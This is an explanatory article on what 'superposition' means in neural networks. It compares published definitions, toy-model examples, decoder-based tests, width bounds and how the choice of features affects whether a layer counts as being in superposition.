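# What superposition in neural networks means, and whether it describes a layer or a whole network

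## What is superposition, and why is its definition unclear?

Superposition is the claim that an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a car. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. It matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its output. If features share dimensions, researchers can't find them all by looking at neurons one at a time.

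The short definition leaves open what "a network" is, since it could mean one layer or all the layers together, and which dimensions to count. Published definitions differ on both points. (Quantum superposition, and the merging of several trained models into one set of weights, are other uses of the word.)

### The parts of a small transformer

Much of the debate concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A small example is a transformer with eight layers that predicts the next word of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token. This list is a vector, which can be thought of as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. An activation vector is the vector that a given input produces at a given place in the network. That place is an activation site, and the number of entries in the vector is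 the site's width, *m*.

Each layer works on the vector in two steps. First, a set of attention heads, say eight, brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately, using 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This rule is called the ReLU, and many transformers use a smoother version. The 2,048 outputs form another activation vector, which a further set of weights turns back into 512 numbers.

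The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it, so after layer 6 the vector is the original lookup plus the outputs of the first six layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. After layer 8, a final set of weights converts it into a prediction.

Even in this small network, the number of features might exceed any of several totals: the 512 dimensions in the residual stream, the 2,048 neurons in one MLP, or the 16,384 neurons in all eight MLPs.

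### Directions, sparsity and interference

Most work on superposition assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction at some site. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write the activation vector in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The familiar example is that the word vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers disagree about what else counts as a feature.

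To read a feature, one measures how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. If all the feature directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), each reading is exact because no other feature contributes to it. But a space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions. Orthogonal directions are independent, meaning that none can be produced by combining the others, and an *m*-dimensional space has at most *m* independent directions. The small transformer's residual stream can therefore hold at most 512 features this way.

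Many more directions fit if the angles between them can deviate slightly from 90 degrees. For any fixed small deviation, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *m*. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine of around 0.04, so they are within two or three degrees of a right angle. These deviations cause interference, which means that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other feature that is present.

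Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then rebuild them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were dense (present on most or all inputs), the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

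The pentagon shows why sparsity helps. Its arrows have length 1, and neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a reading of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the two farther features each get −0.81, although all four are absent. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the false positive readings too, but it also lowers the true one. If two features are present at strength 1 and are the two neighbours of a third, their arrows add up to exactly the vector that the third feature would produce alone at strength 0.62. If features are rare, guessing the single feature is usually right.

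For the same reason, the exponential number of directions is a poor guide to the number of usable features. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries. If each feature is present with some fixed probability, adding features also increases how many are present at once, so the number that can be recovered grows only in proportion to *m*. The constant of proportionality is larger when features are sparser.

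### Polysemantic neurons and the origin of the idea

The puzzle behind superposition came from attempts to label neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many neurons with a plain meaning, such as detectors for curves of a given orientation. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have no visual property in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Such neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

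The word "superposition" had already entered the field through research on language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word with several senses when a method gives it a single vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Their answer was that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses would have had separately:

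tie ≈ α₁·tie₁ + α₂·tie₂ + α₃·tie₃ + …

The subscripts stand for the word's senses, such as the garment and the drawn match, and in their model each weight is proportional to how often that sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses, retrained the vectors, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. With ten merged pairs, the cosine between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even after merging replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

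They then searched for a single set of directions from which they could build each word vector using at most five. In a 300-dimensional space, about 2,000 of these "discourse atoms" worked best. For "tie", the method returned one atom close to "trousers" and "blouse", one close to "goalless" and "equaliser", one close to "wires" and "cables", and one close to "soprano", which Arora and colleagues count as an error.

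In this work, superposition means addition, much as it does for waves. The finding that the atoms outnumber the dimensions is separate from this definition.

Olah and colleagues used "superposition" differently, for a step from one layer to the next. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects only cars. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that the reason is a shortage of neurons, and that spreading the feature saves neurons while still letting a later layer separate cars from dogs, as long as the two seldom appear together.

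In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues defined superposition as a model representing more features than it has dimensions. They also gave the first demonstration of it in which the true features were known, using toy networks and features they had generated themselves. They said it was very unclear how much of this demonstration carries over to real networks.

If superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, polysemantic neurons don't prove it. For example, two neurons can represent two features along orthogonal directions that each lie at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this as an alternative to superposition in explaining polysemantic neurons, along with noise during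 training that encourages a network to spread one feature over several neurons. Finding a neuron that responds to both cats and cars therefore doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

### Three published wordings

Elhage and colleagues apply the term "superposition" to models that "represent more features than they have dimensions". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, applies it to "a neural network layer of dimension n" that may linearly represent many more than *n* features. Bereska and Gavves state it as a hypothesis: "Neural networks represent more features than they have neurons", by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

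Applied literally to the small transformer, these definitions give different answers, although they look like paraphrases of each other and were probably meant as such. Suppose the residual stream after layer 6 carries 10,000 features and the network has no others. Or suppose instead that each of the eight layers cancels the features before it and adds 400 new ones, for a total of 3,200.

| Wording, taken literally | 10,000 features at one site | 400 different features after each layer |
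|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: models, dimensions | Yes, if "dimensions" means the width of 512 | Yes if one pools the layers and compares 3,200 with 512; no if one takes each layer alone |
| Templeton and colleagues: one layer, its *n* dimensions | Yes, 10,000 against 512 | No, 400 against 512 |
| Bereska and Gavves: networks, neurons | No, 10,000 against 16,384 | No, 3,200 against 16,384 |

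In context, all three definitions are about an activation vector at one site. Just before their hypothesis, Bereska and Gavves describe a single *n*-dimensional representation whose features lie along almost orthogonal directions, so they surely don't intend the bottom row. Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test that applies to one representation at a time.

Elhage and colleagues also suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Bereska and Gavves repeat the idea, describing a hypothetical larger network in which every neuron stands for one concept. This is a claim about much more than one site, because a larger network has layers and weights and performs computations, while a single vector only stores features. The ambiguity in "models" and "neural networks" therefore affects what superposition means.

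It also matters whether a definition counts neurons or dimensions. In an MLP the two numbers are equal, since each of the 2,048 dimensions is the output of one neuron. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, which makes the MLP's axes special. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that use them, and leave the network's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for special axes, so in their usage the residual stream has dimensions but no neurons. They point out that superposition can occur without neurons, for instance in word vectors. Taken strictly, a definition that counts neurons therefore excludes the word vectors with which the idea began, as well as the experiment of Templeton and colleagues, who worked on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

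"Represent" is the least examined word in all three definitions. Templeton and colleagues narrow it with "linearly", but none of the three includes a test of whether the features can be recovered. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its own definition, which requires overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.

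### How researchers look for features

Each of these definitions requires a list of features to count. Nobody has that list for a trained language model, so researchers estimate it, mostly with two tools.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activation vectors to predict a property chosen in advance, such as whether the text is in French. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the property can be read from the activations at that site, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

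A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does not require a list of properties. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers. Each number in the list is called a latent and is a candidate feature.

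Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the same site, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. These totals are far above any plausible width for the model (Anthropic did not disclose its size), but the researchers set the number of latents before training the autoencoders. They do not estimate how many features the model has, and they think it quite likely that their autoencoders were still orders of magnitude short of that number.

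## How do the definitions for a single layer differ?

The three wordings above differ in what they count, but researchers' formulas for superposition at one activation site differ more. Only some include a decoder, and two of the formulas can hold in a layer that represents no more features than it has dimensions.

One notation covers them all. Let *f* be the list of strengths of *d* features on one input, and let *w*ᵢ be the direction of feature *i*, a vector with *m* entries, where *m* is the width of the site. The activation vector is

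h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where the matrix *W* has the directions as its columns. This is the sum from "Toy Models of Superposition" with different letters. It assumes that the researcher knows the features and their directions, as in toy models.

### Four definitions

The counting definition is the simplest. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the length of a feature's direction, written ‖wᵢ‖, determines whether the model represents that feature. Superposition then means that

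(number of features with ‖wᵢ‖ clearly above 0) > m

This definition has no decoder in it. A feature can have a long direction and still be impossible to read.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, make recovery part of the definition. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Overlap: for every feature *i* in the set, there is another feature *j* in the set with wᵢ·wⱼ ≠ 0.
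2. Recovery: a single decoder reaches R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε for every feature *i* in the set.

The product wᵢ·wⱼ is zero exactly when the two directions are orthogonal. R²ᵢ measures how well the decoder estimates feature *i*:

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate of fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

The decoder's score is 1 if its estimates are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the average. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε. Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of *h* and adds a constant, can meet the tolerance. If only a non-linear decoder can, they call the superposition non-linear.

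Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, ignore strengths and ask only which features are present. Every fᵢ is 0 or 1, there are more features than dimensions, and superposition occurs if some fixed list of numbers *b* makes

ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

positive for exactly the features that are present. Here WᵀWf is the list of readings along each feature's own direction, and *b* shifts each reading by a fixed amount (usually downwards). This is the decoder from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Prieto and colleagues allow any decoder but require accurate strengths on average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only this one decoder, but accept any positive number as the sign that a feature is present. In one version of their problem, the decoder must be right on every input with at most *k* features present. In the other, features are present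 at random, and the decoder must be right with high probability.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses the word for addition alone. Concepts with values z₁, z₂ and so on are in superposition if the activation vector equals

φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

where φ₁(z₁) is a vector that depends only on the value of concept 1, and η depends only on whatever else the input contains. The sum h = Wf is a special case. The general form also covers a concept such as a year, whose vector may move along a curve as the year changes.

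A representation meets this definition only if changing a French statement into a French question shifts the vector by exactly the same amount, and in the same direction, as changing an English statement into an English question. The definition doesn't require features to overlap or concepts to outnumber dimensions, so features on orthogonal directions qualify. It is close to the older usage of Arora and colleagues, in which the vectors for a word's senses add up to the word's vector.

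### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that distinguishes the decoders comes from the survey by Shi and colleagues. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so W = [1, −1] and h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is present with strength 1 on 5% of inputs (p = 0.05), independently of the other.

| Features present | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
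|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p² = 0.0025. The squared error for each feature is then 1, so its mean squared error is also 0.0025. The variance of a feature that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p) = 0.0475. Therefore

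R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − 0.0025/0.0475 ≈ 0.947

For a linear decoder, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and *h*. Write *v* for the variance of each feature. Because the features are independent, the covariance of f₁ and f₁ − f₂ is *v*, and the variance of f₁ − f₂ is 2*v*. Therefore

R² = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

This result does not depend on the probability *p*. Making the features rarer helps the ReLU decoder because the two are active together less often, but it does not help the linear decoder, because feature 2 adds as much variance to *h* as feature 1 does at any *p*.

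At a tolerance of 0.1, these two features are in non-linear superposition. At a tolerance of 0.05, they aren't in superposition, because 0.947 is below the required 0.95 and no decoder does better than 0.948. A yes-or-no answer from this definition is therefore hard to interpret without the tolerance.

A linear decoder also differs from a linear probe. A linear decoder in this sense estimates a number, whereas a linear probe for, say, French text usually applies a threshold to that number, which is a nonlinear step. In the example, the rule "feature 1 is present if h > 0.5" is right on 99.75% of inputs. From the same activations, one researcher could therefore correctly report an R² of 0.5 and another an almost perfect classifier.

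Sharing the dimension also reduces the total mean squared error. If the layer stored only feature 1 and the decoder always output 0 for feature 2, the error would be p = 0.05. With the shared dimension and the ReLU decoder, it is 2p² = 0.005.

### When a linear decoder is enough

The ceiling of 1/2 is one case of a general rule that the best linear R² values of uncorrelated features add up to at most *m*, the number of dimensions. This rule follows from Shi and colleagues' bound on the total error of any linear decoder. The average R² is therefore at most 1/2 for two features in one dimension, and 2/3 for three features in two. If there are more uncorrelated features than dimensions, they can't all be in linear superposition at a small tolerance.

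A linear decoder can sometimes recover correlated features exactly even when they outnumber the layer's dimensions. A feature whose strength is always the sum of two others needs no dimension of its own, because the decoder can add up the other two. More generally, if *d* features vary together in only *m* independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly from *m* dimensions. Real features are closer to this case than independent features are. If "Christmas" tends to occur in the same passages as "December", picking up some of "December" often makes the reading for "Christmas" more accurate. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

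They tested whether networks use it by training autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU at its output arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs of opposite directions. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

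They then trained such networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each Wikipedia passage. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training penalised large weights. The penalty matters because using a ReLU to filter out interference requires directions of length about 1 for all *d* features. Their squared lengths then add up to about *d*, compared with only *m* in the linear solution.

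The definitions therefore seem to disagree about linear models. Elhage and colleagues say their linear model doesn't exhibit superposition. Prieto and colleagues describe principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compressing data, as a form of superposition, and a linear autoencoder learns the same solution. Each description fits the data that group used. A linear model can do no better than keep the *m* most important features on orthogonal directions when features are uncorrelated, but when they are correlated, it can produce more overlapping directions than it has dimensions and still read them.

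The counting definition is hard to apply to the second kind of model because it doesn't specify how long a direction must be to count. For example, if 12 features share two dimensions equally in the linear solution, each direction has length 0.41.

### Five test cases

The table applies each definition to five small layers with independent features.

| Case | Counting | Overlap and recovery | Exact recovery of which features are present | Addition |
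|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on the axes of two neurons | No | No | No | Yes |
| The same pair, rotated by 45 degrees | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two overlapping but independent directions in two dimensions | No | Yes, linear | No | Yes |
| Three directions at 120 degrees in two dimensions, rare features | Yes | Yes, non-linear | Yes, if at most two are present | Yes |
| 100 overlapping directions in 10 dimensions, dense features | Yes | No | No | Yes |

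The "Addition" column is the same throughout because every case has the form h = Wf. Modell's definition distinguishes additive representations from other kinds, regardless of whether a layer has more features than dimensions. In the "Exact recovery" column, the first three cases fail only because Ivanitskiy and colleagues require more features than dimensions. A decoder can easily read the features in those cases.

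### The rotated pair and polysemantic neurons

Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic but doesn't change whether the layer has superposition under any of the definitions. The directions become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still zero. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, uses cases like this to argue that researchers shouldn't treat "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms.

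Chan tells them apart by asking whether some rotation would give every feature its own axis. Turning the rotated pair back by 45 degrees does this. If a layer of width 10,000 represents a million features, no rotation can do it, because the layer has more features than axes.

Chan gives two reasons why the rotated case might not be rare, even though the ReLU pushes training towards aligning features with neurons. Sparse features seldom occur together, so mixing them does the network little harm, and noise or regularisation during training can outweigh that harm.

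Some computations also call for mixing. A ReLU network can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first, which leaves *xy*. Its neurons then respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, although the problem has only two dimensions. Chan acknowledges that one could argue x + y and x − y are the real features here.

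The argument shows that we can't infer superposition from polysemantic neurons alone, but it doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis. Chan doesn't demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Rotation also poorly explains why some neurons in language models respond to plainly unrelated things.

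The distinction still matters in practice. Chan points out that research on "disentangled" representations almost always assumes fewer underlying variables than dimensions. Methods from that research may therefore undo a rotation but not help when there are more features than dimensions.

### Overlap without compression

The third case in the table meets the overlap-and-recovery definition but not the counting definition. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). Measuring along the "cat" direction also picks up 0.6 of "happy". But a decoder can measure along a different direction from the feature's own. Measuring along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and measuring along (0, 1.25) does the reverse.

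Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activations, from its probe vector, which a decoder uses to read it. Linear probes can read features accurately only if each probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be nearly orthogonal to one another. They construct large sets of features that linear probes can read even though their representation vectors all point in almost the same direction, as do their probe vectors. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide, so the representation vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

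Two such features in two dimensions probably should not count as superposition. Nothing has been compressed, and the overlap may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. At a site without special axes, such as the residual stream, one could stretch the space until the two directions are orthogonal and undo the stretch in the weights that follow, as one could with a rotation. This would not work for 100 directions in 10 dimensions, because at most 10 of them can be orthogonal to each other.

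The overlap condition also sets no minimum number of features. Ten features along random directions in a 512-dimensional residual stream meet it, with cosines of around 0.04. Prieto and colleagues do assume more features than dimensions, but their total includes features that the layer drops. For "superposition" to imply compression, the definition must also require more than *m* recoverable features.

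### Three directions, and too many directions

Storing three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, loses some information. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −1/2. If one feature is present at strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU makes them exact by setting the negative ones to zero. If two are present at that strength, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder finds the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. When each feature is present with probability p = 0.05, this ReLU decoder reaches an R² of about 0.97, compared with 0.67 for the best linear decoder.

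Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate such collisions with the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point stands for only one colour, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white. Collisions also matter for Modell's definition if one applies his general notion of a representation, which requires different values to give different vectors. The three directions then fail whenever all three features can occur together.

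For any given set of directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove an exact test of how many features can be present at once. For each feature *i*, the test adds its *k* largest positive products with other features to the absolute values of its *k* − 1 most negative ones. Their decoder is right on every input with up to *k* features present if and only if this sum is below ‖wᵢ‖² for every *i*. The downward shift *b* must be large enough to keep the decoder from detecting an absent feature when *k* others raise its reading, and small enough that it still detects a present feature when *k* − 1 others lower its reading.

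For the three directions, the sum is 1/2 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3, so the decoder is reliable for up to two features at a time. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the sum is 0.31 at k = 1 and 1.43 at k = 2, so the decoder is reliable for only one feature at a time.

In the last case, a layer with 10 dimensions has 100 overlapping directions of full length, which satisfies the counting definition. Suppose every feature has an independent, normally distributed strength on every input. Then no decoder beats the best linear one, so the average R² is at most 10/100 = 0.1. If the features are instead on or off, each present half the time, the layer also fails the test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, because far too many features are present at once.

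But density alone doesn't always prevent recovery. A single dimension can hold any number of on/off features if W = [1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …]. Then *h* is a binary fraction whose digits are the features, and a decoder with unlimited precision can read them all, however dense they are. The directions all overlap, so this code meets both conditions set by Prieto and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a finite width limits nothing unless precision is also limited. How demanding the recovery condition is therefore depends on the limits placed on the decoder.

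### Readable features per dimension

Shi and colleagues handle this by naming the allowed decoders explicitly. Their packing degree is

(size of the largest set of features that an allowed decoder can read and that meets the overlap condition) / m

A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than dimensions. For the two opposite features at p = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the packing degree is 2 if the decoder may use a ReLU and 0 if it must be linear. For the three directions at 120 degrees, it is 1.5 with a ReLU and 0 with a linear decoder. The weights and activations are the same in each comparison.

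Which decoders to allow depends on what one wants to know. A network layer applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, so a decoder of the same form is a reasonable model of what the next layer can read in one step. Elhage and colleagues give this as their reason for including a ReLU in the toy model. A more powerful decoder shows what information is present, whether or not the network could use it.

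The overlap condition can make the packing degree too low. Suppose a layer of width 3 gives one feature its own axis and arranges three more at 120 degrees in the remaining plane. A ReLU decoder can read all four features, but the feature with its own axis overlaps with nothing, so it can't belong to the set, and the packing degree is 3/3 = 1. This problem arises in practice because features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues often include some that have their own dimension and others that share. Counting readable features without requiring overlap would avoid it.

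Elhage and colleagues have a measure that leaves out the decoder. The dimensionality of feature *i* is

‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself)

A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it is orthogonal to all the others, 1/2 for each of two opposite features, 2/3 for each of the three at 120 degrees, and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. In any layer, these values add up to at most *m*. They describe how features divide up the space, but they depend only on *W*, so they are the same whether or not the features are rare enough to read.

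### How wide a layer must be

The choice of decoder also affects how many dimensions a layer needs. Suppose that a layer represents *d* features, of which at most *k* are present on any input. Garg and colleagues ask what width allows one linear map to estimate every strength to within ε on every such input. Up to factors that depend on ε, they prove that

- a width of k² × log d is enough, and
- a width of (k² / log k) × log(d/k) is necessary.

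Sparse optimisation needs less width. This decoder picks the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among those that would produce the observed *h*. A classical result in compressed sensing shows that it recovers every strength exactly at a width proportional to k × log(d/k), if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Elhage and colleagues note that such algorithms are more powerful than the decoder in their toy model, so the limits of compressed sensing also apply to the toy model.

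For a fixed *k*, both widths grow only with the logarithm of *d*, so the number of features can be exponential in the width. The earlier limit, proportional to *m*, applies when *k* grows with *d*. The decoders differ in how much more width they need when more features are present at once.

The square in the linear case comes from adding up interference. If *k* features are present and all shift a reading in the same direction, the total error stays below ε only if each contributes less than ε/k. Random directions in *m* dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√m, so *m* has to be at least about k²/ε².

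With the construction that Garg and colleagues use, about 22,000 dimensions are enough to represent a million features with ten present at a time and errors below 0.5. With 100 present at a time, the construction takes 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own. The same tenfold increase in *k* raises the width for sparse optimisation only about eightfold.

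Garg and colleagues prove the same quadratic lower bound for on/off features when each linear probe has a bias and a ReLU, because the output is positive exactly when the linear reading exceeds some threshold. The bound applies to decoders that never fail on any allowed input, so it is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where the ReLU decoder did far better than the linear one. R² is an average, so the ReLU decoder could score well there despite failing on one input in 400.

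A layer can be much narrower without that guarantee. On a typical input, some interfering features raise a reading and others lower it, so their contributions partly cancel. In 512 dimensions, ten features with products of 0.044 could add up to an error of 0.44 in the worst case, but a typical total is about 0.14. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions, their ReLU decoder identifies exactly the right features with high probability when up to roughly m/log d features are present at random. Their guarantee for every input covers only about √m features.

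Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a similar result for linear readout. For any one fixed set of *k* present features, a width proportional to k × log d is enough with high probability. Linear readout therefore needs quadratic width only if it must work on every input. Sparse optimisation can work on every input without quadratic width, but a single layer can't carry it out. All these widths are for storing and reading features, and computing new ones is a separate problem.

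Garg and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues also define linear recovery differently, so they can classify the same features differently. In the example with a million features and 22,000 dimensions, every linear reading is within 0.5 of the true strength, so for on/off features a threshold at 0.5 identifies exactly which ones are present. Yet if the features are uncorrelated, their average linear R² is at most 22,000/1,000,000, or about 0.02. R² depends on the error divided by the feature's variance. A feature that is present on one input in 100,000 has a variance of only 0.00001, so small errors on all the other inputs are enough to make its R² low. Garg and colleagues would call these features linearly accessible, while under the definition of Prieto and colleagues they are in non-linear superposition.

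## How does the choice of features change the answer?

Every definition above depends on a list of features, and nobody has a complete list for a trained network. Two researchers who start from different lists can agree about every weight and activation and still disagree about superposition.

The result of Elhage and colleagues' formal test for superposition depends heavily on which features are listed. A representation exhibits superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible, where *W* has one column for each listed feature. WᵀW can't be invertible if the list has more features than the layer has dimensions. Taken literally, the test is also positive if the list includes even one feature that the layer ignores, because a column of zeros makes the matrix non-invertible too. The list should therefore contain only features that the layer represents, but this requires knowing what counts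 as representing a feature.

### Working definitions of a feature

The broadest definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues consider is any function of the input. Suppose one neuron detects cats and another detects cars. Then "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are also functions of the input, and a linear decoder can read both exactly. That makes four features in two dimensions, and by the same reasoning any layer would be in superposition. Elhage and colleagues reject this definition because cats and cars seem to be features in a way that the two mixtures are not.

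A narrower definition of a feature includes only properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues object that a network might use properties that nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, discovered an important chemical structure, researchers might not recognise it at first. The definition also doesn't settle how finely to divide properties. "Dog", "terrier" and "terrier on a sofa" are all easy to understand, and a list of features could include any or all of them.

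Even if a property is understandable and can be read from a layer, the layer may not store it separately. In the word-list autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the decoder's R² for the word "Beatles" was above 0.5 on new passages, but near zero when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. The decoder was mostly predicting the word from others that tend to occur with it. One could say either that the layer represents "Beatles" or that it represents a topic that predicts "Beatles".

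Under a third definition, which Elhage and colleagues had in mind when they wrote their paper, a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. This allows for features that people don't understand, and it excludes "cat plus car" if large networks never have a neuron for it. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they aren't very attached to it. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can train the larger network and check. Nor does it specify how large is large enough. A network with more neurons might replace its "dog" neuron with one for each breed, and the number of features would then depend on the size of the imagined network.

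One could instead count only the properties that later layers use. Researchers can test this by changing a feature's value in the activations and measuring whether the output changes as expected. Shi and colleagues treat this evidence as separate from evidence that a decoder can recover the feature, because a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value accurately. This definition excludes properties that only a probe can find, but it doesn't determine which directions are the features. If later layers use both "cat" and "car", a change along the direction halfway between them also affects the output. The result also depends on the inputs tested, since a network may use a property only for rare tasks.

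### Sixteen features or eight

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) works through an example that Thorpe devised in 1989 to compare codes in neuroscience. A layer of on/off neurons has to represent one coloured shape at a time. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects. The features could be the 16 combinations, such as "red circle", or the eight separate colours and shapes.

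| Code | Neurons | More features than dimensions, counting 16 combinations? | Counting 8 colours and shapes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each combination | 16 | No, 16 against 16 | No, 8 against 16 |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | Yes, 16 against 8 | No, 8 against 8 |
| A four-digit binary number for each combination | 4 | Yes, 16 against 4 | Yes by count, but they generally have no directions of their own |

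In the eight-neuron code, a red circle turns on the "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron. If the features are colours and shapes, each has its own axis and none overlap. If the features are colour-shape combinations, the direction for "red circle" is the sum of two axes and overlaps with the directions for "red square" and "blue circle".

The second description also passes the recovery tests. Along the red-circle direction, a red circle has a reading of 2, objects that share only its colour or shape have a reading of 1, and all others have a reading of 0. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves 1 for the red circle and 0 for everything else. A linear decoder can't do this, and if all 16 objects are equally common, its best R² is 0.4 for each combination. Under the overlap-and-recovery definition, this layer is in non-linear superposition if one lists 16 features, but not in superposition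 if one lists eight.

The decoder works because only one object is present at a time. A red circle with a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, so the list of 16 fails the recovery condition if such pairs are common. The code with one neuron per combination avoids this problem because each pair of objects turns on its own pair of neurons.

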